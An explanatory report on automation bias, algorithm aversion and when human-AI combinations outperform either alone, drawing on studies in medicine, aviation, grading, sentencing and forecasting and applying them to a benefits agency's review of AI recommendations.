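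Divided attention is central to their explanation. Operators who had only the automated system to watch generally noticed when it failed, but they missed failures when they also had manual tasks to do. Experts missed them as well as novices, and practice alone did not prevent this. Moving attention to whichever task seems to need it is sensible until the aid fails. Each unchecked recommendation that appears to turn out well gives the person more reason to skip the next check. An officer who never hears about her wrongful suspensions will think that all her unchecked decisions turned out well.

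Attention also helps to explain why some people look at the contradictory evidence and still follow the wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey suggest that they may not properly take in what they see. An agency can check its logs to see whether an officer opened the bank statements before she accepted a wrong recommendation. If she didn't open them, the agency should look at her workload and how much time she has to check. If she did, she may need a screen that makes the conflict easier to see. Attention can also decline over long periods of monitoring, even when nothing competes for it.

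Calling someone complacent requires a standard for how much checking would have been enough. If a recommendation is wrong once in a thousand files and the error is easy to reverse, the officer may waste time by reading every bank statement instead of working on harder claims.

### Saved effort

Accepting advice saves work. From *Does automation bias decision-making?* and the studies that followed, Skitka and her colleagues concluded that people with automated cues put less effort into seeking other information or thinking through what they have. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes their conclusion.

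A little extra work can change what reviewers do. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the correct one.

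Participants who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also made fewer unnecessary changes to figures that were already right, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68 per cent compared with 66 per cent in the other group. This difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

Whether that trade is acceptable depends on which error does more harm. If an officer must write a justification to reject a suspension but can accept it with one click, she will probably reject fewer, and claimants will be harmed by the wrong ones she accepts. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether a suggestion is right and another supply the corrections.

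The kind of error affected how often participants caught it much more than the extra typing did. They caught 82 per cent of figures with a typing mistake and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. They may have got those tables wrong without any AI suggestion, but the study had no unaided group to check this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more when they struggle to check an answer independently.

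An agency can therefore expect its officers to catch a wrong date of birth far more often than a misapplied rule about savings, but the model may need the most supervision when it applies that rule.

### Trust and first answers

People also accept advice because earlier advice was right. Research that Beck and colleagues cite found that users relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. In their own experiment, Beck and colleagues made the first three AI figures either all right or all wrong, but this had no clear effect on how participants handled the next seven. Three figures may be too few to build or destroy trust, and participants who failed to notice the early errors had no reason to trust the AI less.

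People's existing attitudes toward AI were a better predictor. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view missed more of the errors and were less accurate overall. This is a correlation, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

Advice can influence judgment even when people have no reason to trust it, through an effect called anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question. An AI recommendation is a much more persuasive anchor because it is usually relevant. An officer who sees "Suspend payment" before she opens the file may read a £200 transfer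 from the claimant's mother as wages, when she might otherwise have read it as a gift. One remedy is to have her record her own answer before she sees the advice.

### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

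Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in almost 80 per cent of cases when the suggestion was right, but in less than 20 per cent when it was wrong, according to RSNA, the radiology society that published the study. Experience helped, but accuracy still fell from 82 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was.

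The radiologists always had a suggestion, so the gap between 80 and 20 per cent combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. Separating the two requires readings without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery.

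Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of these falsely marked scans as unremarkable when reading alone, but only 23.3 per cent when they saw the AI's marks. The rate fell from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3 per cent for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that long experience keeps readers from being misled by false marks, especially since the mammography study found a large drop among very experienced readers.

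*Black Box Warning* describes a study of patient care in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. The acceptance rate is lower than the mammography figures, which may be due to the task as much as the setting, because a doctor can check a heart tracing against clear criteria.

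### Fluent wording and physicians trained in AI

A chatbot gives an argument along with its answer, and the argument for a wrong diagnosis can read as smoothly as the argument for a right one. People tend to find easy-to-read statements more believable. An unsure colleague may also hesitate, whereas a chatbot can present a guess in the same confident prose as a fact. This explanation is plausible, but Sánchez (2026) found no study that had tested it directly in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning.

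A trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, shows that doctors can accept such errors even after training. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions as well as their usual references. One group received unaltered suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

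Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded the diagnostic reasoning. The group that received errors averaged 73.3 per cent and the other group 84.9 per cent, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases in the group with errors and 90.5 per cent in the other. These scores cover all six cases, so the effect on the three altered ones was probably larger. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores on the altered cases was about 23 points.

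Training did not fully protect these physicians from accepting wrong advice. All of them had been trained, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source would mislead physicians. If so, the trial may have measured the ordinary effect of bad information rather than a particular tendency to trust AI. Qazi and colleagues cannot rule this out because nobody in their trial received the same errors from a person. Testing it would require a control group that read the same wrong suggestions but believed a colleague had written them. Comparing the two groups' performance would show whether physicians gave the advice extra weight because it came from an AI.

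Testing whether the wrong suggestions did harm would require another group working without any suggestions. These physicians could have scored roughly 73.3 per cent alone, in which case the wrong suggestions neither helped nor harmed them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, however, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy below the participants' baseline.

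An earlier experiment came close to making the comparison needed to test Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label, and radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it. This supports the view that bad advice misleads people whatever its source, at least for short advice about an image. Nobody has shown that the same is true of a long exchange with a chatbot.

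Whether officers are more likely to accept wrong advice from AI than from a colleague would affect how an agency tries to protect them. If they are equally vulnerable to both, a warning about AI will do little, and they need evidence that does not come from the adviser. In either case, a model's error can do wider harm because the model can repeat it across the whole agency, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the few people who ask him.

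### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as distinct from using a tool to assist one's own reasoning. Its three experiments gave 1,372 participants short reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

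Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o while they worked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It was wrong about half the time. Participants opened it on slightly more than half of the problems, and when it was wrong they usually adopted its answer.

| Experiment | Condition | Wrong answers followed after consulting the chatbot |
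|---|---|---|
| First | No time limit | 79.8% |
| Second | No time limit | 74.6% |
| Second | 30 seconds per problem | 72.3% |
| Third | No payment for accuracy or feedback | 80.0% |
| Third | Payment for accuracy and feedback | 57.7% |

These rates overstate the harm the chatbot did. Some participants who followed a wrong answer would have given the same answer alone, since the problems are designed to tempt people into it. People who found a problem hard may also have been more likely to consult the chatbot. It is fairer to compare everyone who had access to the chatbot with a randomly assigned group that did not. In the first experiment, people without access answered 45.8 per cent of problems correctly. People with access answered 71.0 per cent correctly when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage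 points, and right ones raised it by about 25. The two results average about 51 per cent, so people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time still did slightly better than people without one.

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident than their results justified. Their confidence averaged 77.0 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent among people without access, and it was not significantly lower among those who had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each problem and were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. An agency that asks officers to escalate files they feel unsure about would miss many errors of this kind.

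A 30-second time limit reduced accuracy with and without the chatbot, but hardly changed the share of wrong answers that people followed. It did make them less able to find a better answer. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong rejected its answer and got the problem right 19.7 per cent of the time. Under time pressure, they did so only 6.2 per cent of the time. An officer in a hurry may sense that a recommendation is wrong but have no time to work out what the decision should be.

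In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each problem whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without payment or feedback. But they were also more accurate without the chatbot, getting 64.2 per cent of problems right compared with 42.4 per cent. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell to 45.5 per cent in the paid group and 30.7 per cent in the unpaid group. Payment and feedback did not reduce the drop in accuracy caused by the chatbot's wrong answers.

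Because these participants received payment and feedback together, the experiment cannot show which mattered. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, without immediate feedback, and it had no clear effect. This hints that feedback may be more useful than payment, but the bonus was small and most people had no chance of winning it. Benefits offices can rarely give immediate feedback, because a tribunal may take months to decide whether a suspension was wrong.

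Shaw and Nave note that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. Suppose a model and an officer answer the same yes-or-no question on 1,000 files. The model is right on 95 per cent of them, the officer is right on 80 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 230 files, and the model will be right on 190 of these, so the officer should usually defer unless she has specific evidence that the model lacks. If the model is right only half the time, they will disagree on 500 files and she will be right on 400 of them.

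Only the participants who were told after each problem whether their answer was wrong had a direct sign that their chatbot resembled the second model. ChatGPT's usual performance may have given the others good reason to expect the first model. The experiments therefore show that people can fail to notice when a normally useful tool has become unreliable, but not how often a tool with its normal error rate would mislead them.

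### Shared responsibility

People may check less when they feel that somebody else is also responsible for the decision. An officer may assume that the developers tested the model, that her manager approved it and that an appeal will correct any wrongful suspension. The developers, the manager and the appeal panel may also be relying on her to catch errors.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a possible remedy in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors in the flight simulator. What people have to answer for matters, because an officer with a target of forty files a day is mainly accountable for speed.

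Adding a second person does not necessarily help. In another of the group's simulator studies, two-person crews followed wrong instructions (commission errors) and missed unannounced problems (omission errors) as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. An officer who has learned to question recommendations may still assume that a file that has none is in order.

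### Conditions that raise or lower acceptance

Researchers have repeatedly found that students, pilots, radiologists and other physicians accept wrong automated advice. The size of the effect in real work is much less certain. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on clinical AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The evidence about what makes the effect stronger or weaker varies in quality.

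| Condition | Acceptance of wrong advice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks compete for attention | Higher | Replicated in simulators, with novices and experts |
| The person has little experience of the task | Higher | Found in more than one imaging study, but the samples are small and disagree about veterans |
| The person trusts or likes AI | Higher | Found by both Beck and colleagues and Shaw and Nave, but only as a correlation |
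| The advice is hard to check | Higher | Reported in more than one source, but Beck and colleagues had no unaided group |
| Rejecting advice takes extra work | Higher | One large experiment with AI suggestions, consistent with older survey research |
| Earlier advice was right | Possibly higher | Conflicting results |
| Time is short | Little change, but fewer successful corrections | One experiment |
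| The person is accountable for accuracy | Lower | One simulator experiment |
| The person receives payment for accuracy and immediate feedback | Lower | One experiment, which did not separate the two |
| The person has had training about AI errors | Possibly lower | One simulator study found fewer commission errors, and Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group |

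## Anticipating when people will reject good advice

Rejecting a good model's advice can do as much harm as following a bad model's. In the earlier example, the model was wrong on 50 of 1,000 files, and officers caught ten of its errors. If they also rejected 60 of its 950 correct recommendations, the agency would make 100 wrong decisions, twice as many as if it had followed the model every time. Managers can easily miss this because each rejection looks like the careful oversight they asked for. But they can't simply discourage rejections, since an officer sometimes has information the model lacks.

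### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is known to decide better than they do. The best-known experiments on it are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In several of them, participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, while others did not. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. In the first experiment, roughly two-thirds of those who had not seen the model at work chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had.

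Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided a forecasting model even after seeing it outperform a human forecaster. They concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a benefits officer may forgive a colleague who mistakes a tax refund for wages, but stop using a model after it does so once.

She will probably see such an error early. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time has nearly a four-in-five chance of being wrong at least once in her first 30 files. But early errors do not always put people off. They had no clear effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

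### A little control over the output

A 2003 survey of 240 firms found that many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and that those that did made fewer forecasting errors. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites this survey as background and tests whether people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its answers. Participants predicted students' test scores and chose between their own forecasts and a model's. About a third chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each one by up to ten points. A limit of two points worked almost as well, so people seem to care more about having some control than about how much they have.

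In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task. Their 280 online participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather and the time, and could earn up to £5 for accuracy. The researchers told everyone that the model's average error was 80 bikes. Participants who declined to use the model predicted without seeing its output.

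| What participants could do with the prediction | Share who chose the model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Use it unchanged or not at all | 51.1% | 128.3 bikes |
| Change it by up to 50 bikes | 73.9% | 109.5 bikes |
| Change it by any amount | No choice offered | 100.0 bikes |

Letting people change the model's predictions reduced the average error because it kept them from working without the model. But people who could change every prediction freely still had a larger average error than the 80 bikes quoted for the model, and Bohlen and colleagues note that most changes made the predictions worse. Of the 68 participants who outperformed the model, 67 had access to its predictions. Showing people how the model worked had no significant effect on whether they chose it, though the study was too small to detect a slight effect.

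An agency could let officers adjust an income estimate within a fixed range, but they can't move a recommendation to suspend a payment two points up or down. Officers might instead choose when the suspension starts or which document to request first, though these experiments did not test that kind of control. It could also make officers more willing to use a model that performs worse than they do, so an agency should offer it only after comparing the model's performance with theirs.

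### Algorithm appreciation

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite pattern in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. People generally gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised their answer, and the researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. For example, an officer who first estimates an income of £1,000, receives advice of £1,200 and settles on £1,100 has moved halfway, so the advice has a weight of 50 per cent.

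Differences between the experiments can explain much of the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly among people who had seen the algorithm make errors, while Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen how accurate the advice was. Logg and colleagues also let people partly accept advice, whereas the business-student experiments made them choose between the model and a person. The results also depend on what the algorithm is compared with. Logg and colleagues mostly compared it with advice from other people, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its answer and their own.

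This last result suggests that some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is people's confidence in themselves. Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals, who gave advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. An agency's most experienced officers may therefore be the hardest to persuade, even on files where the model would have helped them.

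General attitude surveys don't show which reaction to expect. When Sunstein and Reisch asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm in various settings, respondents split about equally. Some moved towards the algorithm after learning more about it, but many did not. A pilot that shows officers the model's real errors would be more informative than asking them beforehand whether they would use the model.

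### Cadets and the public

In military decisions, rejecting good advice can be fatal. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample was also university-educated and no older than 25. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer.

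On the easier aircraft, where participants could check the AI's suggestion against a guide, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. The public rejected correct advice in 45.1 per cent of trials and the cadets in 44.4 per cent. Both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and the cadets were better only at avoiding bad advice.

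However, the rejection figures are probably too high. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 trials, about the number of easier trials in which they received any AI suggestion, so they seem to include trials in which cadets were already right and had no reason to change their answer. The imbalance may remain after correcting for this. If half the suggestions were correct and cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice (77 per cent), then among the suggestions that contradicted their first answers, cadets would have rejected about half of the correct ones but followed only about a tenth of the wrong ones.

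The cadets also paid more attention to evidence about the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain their better judgment, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task in practice, and took part in 2025, three years after the public.

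### The effect of the "AI" label

Experiments that keep the advice the same and change only who is said to have given it can show whether people react to the advice or to its source. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, because some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2. A list showed which of the five answers were correct. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had.

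When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with about 1.6 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22 per cent of the colleague group's distance from the fair mark. When the mark was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

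The AI label therefore made teachers correct an unfairly low mark less, even though they were wary of AI graders. Their average willingness to let AI grade was slightly below zero on a scale from −5 to +5. People who say they distrust an AI may still defer to it, so an agency cannot predict rejections from a staff survey.

The reason for the difference is less certain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI seem competent, but teachers rated the supposed colleague's ability higher than the AI's in both cases. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may partly have been justifying that choice. For a benefits agency, the lesson is to count rejections of "suspend" and "pay" recommendations separately. Officers could be sceptical of a model's generous recommendations and defer to its severe ones, and a single override rate would hide this.

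### Judges who overrule risk scores

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges in Virginia used risk scores in real sentencing decisions. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason was that judges remained lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more often. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy. This leniency looks like a prediction error if the only aim is to prevent crime, but a judge could agree with the prediction and still reject the sentence it implied. More training in how the score works would change little in such cases, because the disagreement is about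 the purpose of the sentence.

In the research on bail overrides mentioned earlier, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that only the best 10 per cent of judges outperformed the algorithm. Most of the other judges' overrides were no better than choosing at random which defendants to treat differently.

The successful minority of judges appeared to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, while the others appeared to overreact to conspicuous events. This evidence on causes is only suggestive, but it fits Meehl's broken-leg example. Banning overrides would have removed the successful judges' improvements as well as the others' mistakes. If an agency can identify officers whose overrides reliably help, it could give them more discretion or ask them to review their colleagues' overrides.

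### Alerts that are usually wrong

Some rejections are a reasonable response to a tool that interrupts too often. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are improper. Software that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the proper claims will produce 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones. An officer who dismisses every alert will be right 84 per cent of the time, but will miss all 18 improper claims that the software found.

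Repeated false alarms can lead people to dismiss alerts out of habit, which clinicians call alert fatigue. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Those rates alone do not show that the clinicians were wrong, because a doctor may correctly dismiss an alert about an old allergy entry when they already know that the patient tolerates the drug.

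Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined whether clinicians were right to override alerts about outpatient prescriptions. Clinicians had overridden about half of more than 150,000 alerts, and reviewers judged 53 per cent of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. The figure was 92 per cent for allergy alerts but only 12 per cent for recommendations about patients with poor kidney function. Making every alert harder to dismiss would waste time on the allergy alerts. Removing the least useful alerts could give doctors more time to consider the kidney warnings.

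### Tools that people stop using

People can also reject an entire tool, which leaves no individual overrides to examine. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 British general practices to receive AI stethoscopes or continue as usual. The device recorded the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds, then indicated whether the patient might have any of three heart conditions.

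Practices with the device detected heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The difference was not statistically significant, and Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the interval includes an increase of at most 2 per cent.

Doctors rarely used the AI stethoscope. The 96 practices had 701,933 registered patients but recorded 12,725 examinations with it, fewer than two for every 100 patients. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that after 12 months, 70 per cent of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker explains that in some practices the device added steps and did not work well with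 the electronic records. False alarms may also have discouraged doctors, since two-thirds of the patients flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it.

The researchers also found that patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely as similar patients in the other practices to be diagnosed with heart failure, and 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. Medcalf, writing for Imperial College London, whose researchers led the trial, interprets this as a sign that the device performed well and that low use limited its benefits.

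That may be right, but this second comparison was not randomised. Doctors chose whom to examine, and a commenter on StatsChat notes that these patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease. Lumley adds that the researchers had enough data to include only about half of them. It is therefore unclear whether the practices abandoned a useful device or one that would have made little difference. Either way, an agency should check how often staff still open a tool several months after its launch, because many officers may try it in the first week out of curiosity and later return to their old routine.

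### Telling justified rejection from costly rejection

An agency can't tell from the override rate alone whether officers are right to override. It has to find out what the correct decision was in a sample of rejected recommendations. Suppose reviewers examine 200 rejections and find that the officer was right in 80 and the model in 120. Following the model in all 200 would have produced 40 fewer errors. But suppose that in 50 of these files the officer cited a document the model had never received, and was right in 40 of them. Those 50 overrides prevented a net 30 errors, while the other 150 added a net 70. The agency should preserve overrides based on documents the model lacks and try to reduce the others.

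Counting right and wrong overrides equally is fair only if both errors do equal harm. If wrongly suspending a valid claim does three times as much harm as paying an improper one, an officer who rejects advice to suspend does more good than harm overall if she is right more than a quarter of the time.

For this analysis, the system should save what was on the screen, the officer's final decision and her reason for rejecting the advice. A short list of reasons could separate new information, a suspected data error, a disagreement about policy and general doubt about the recommendation. Officers in a hurry may choose the first reason listed, so reviewers should check a few of the recorded reasons against the files. If the system also records the officer's answer before she sees the advice, the agency can distinguish people who changed their minds from people who agreed all along. The West Point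 figures apparently do not separate these two groups.

Later outcomes can mislead because of the selective labels problem. If an officer wrongly rejects a "pay" recommendation, for example, the claimant may never appeal, and the mistake may go unrecorded. The agency therefore needs experienced staff to decide a random sample of files in which officers rejected "pay" and "suspend" recommendations. These staff should not see the recommendation or the officer's decision. Including some files with accepted recommendations would show whether officers are rejecting the right ones.

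The right remedy may depend on the officer and the type of advice. If several officers reject the same alert and are usually right, the threshold or the data probably needs to change. If one officer's overrides are usually wrong, she may benefit from seeing how those cases turned out, but the agency needs enough overrides to judge, because an officer could easily be right in 12 of 20 by chance. If officers are deliberately sparing a group of claimants whom the model correctly predicts will break a rule, managers have to decide whether the agency wants that leniency.

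Managers should not set a target for reducing overrides. The easiest way for officers to meet it is to accept more recommendations without reading the file. The agency would then lose the justified rejections first, since those often take the most work.

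## Deciding which cases go to the person, the AI or both

An agency that knows how often its officers accept wrong advice and reject correct advice can work out whether they should receive advice at all. An officer with a model's advice may decide some files better than either would alone, but other files are better left to just one of them. The best choice for a file depends less on overall accuracy than on whether the officer and the model make the same errors and how well the officer chooses when they disagree.

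### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. If an officer alone is right on 80 per cent of files, a model alone on 90 per cent and the officer using the model on 86 per cent, there is augmentation but no synergy. The agency would have made fewer errors by following the model every time.

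*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the combination. It expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation of officers' accuracy is 5 percentage points, a g of 0.64 is a gain of 3.2 points. Using this common unit allowed experiments that measured accuracy to be pooled with others that measured error or quality.

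Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second result depended on which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

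In one study, people working with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task, but more accurate than either alone on another. Participants for both tasks came from the same pool and used the same interface, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. People classifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

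Most of those experiments used older systems, often simple classifiers, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI, which produces text or images. They gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Each effect size measures one comparison, and one experiment can supply several. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

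The −0.35 is based on much less evidence than the 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came from researchers who had also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to −0.20, so its direction is better established than its size. The 0.53 may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

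AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis. They searched for papers, screened them, read them and extracted the figures, and they will repeat the process as new papers appear. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different family check samples of 30. That model agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions made after a full reading, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These samples are small, and the researchers acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors.

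They also looked for conditions that were associated with better results, such as giving the person and the AI different parts of a task. They call this part of the analysis exploratory because the conditions overlap between experiments and they did not correct for testing many of them, which raises the chance that some look significant by luck.

The two analyses differ on whether people who are better than the AI benefit from using it. In the 2024 analysis they clearly did, but in the 2026 analysis people with AI outperformed people alone by a wide margin only when the AI was the stronger of the two. An agency whose officers outperform its model therefore can't assume that the model will improve their decisions.

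### A thousand cases

Suppose an officer and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question on 1,000 files. The officer is right on 800 and the AI on 900, and their errors are independent, meaning the AI is as likely to be right on the files the officer gets wrong as on the others. Both are right on 720 files (80 per cent of the AI's 900). Only the AI is right on 180, only the officer is right on 80, and both are wrong on 20.

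The officer decides after seeing the AI's answer, and keeps her own answer if the two agree. Suppose that when they disagree, she accepts 70 per cent of the advice that would correct her and 30 per cent of the advice that would mislead her. The last column of the table shows what happens if she accepts 60 per cent of the misleading advice instead.

| Who is right before they compare answers | Files | Finally right, 30% of misleading advice accepted | Finally right, 60% of misleading advice accepted |
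|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Only the AI | 180 | 126 | 126 |
| Only the officer | 80 | 56 | 32 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 902 | 878 |

The officer does slightly better than the AI alone if she gets 902 answers right with its help. If she gets 878 right, that is still well above the 800 she would get on her own, but the agency would have got more right answers by using the AI alone.

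The 260 disagreements decide the result. Compared with following the AI on every file, the officer gains 56 right answers by correcting its errors and loses 54 by rejecting good advice, which leaves her two ahead. In general, when the AI is more accurate and agreed answers stand, synergy requires that

AI errors the person corrects > good advice the person rejects

This is difficult because a more accurate AI leaves her fewer errors to correct and gives her more good advice that she might reject. Here she can improve on the AI in 80 files and do worse in 180. If she rejects 30 per cent of the good advice, she can outperform the AI only by keeping her own answer in more than 67.5 per cent of the 80 files where only she is right. Augmentation is much easier because she only has to accept more good advice (126 files) than misleading advice (24 or 48).

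*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the condition formally and calls it human correction. If the person is more accurate than the AI, the mirror-image condition is that she must accept good advice in more cases than wrong advice. Both results assume that the person keeps her answer when the AI agrees with it, but people sometimes change it. The count then has to include right answers lost this way and any shared errors that the person notices on a second look.

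### The dominance trap

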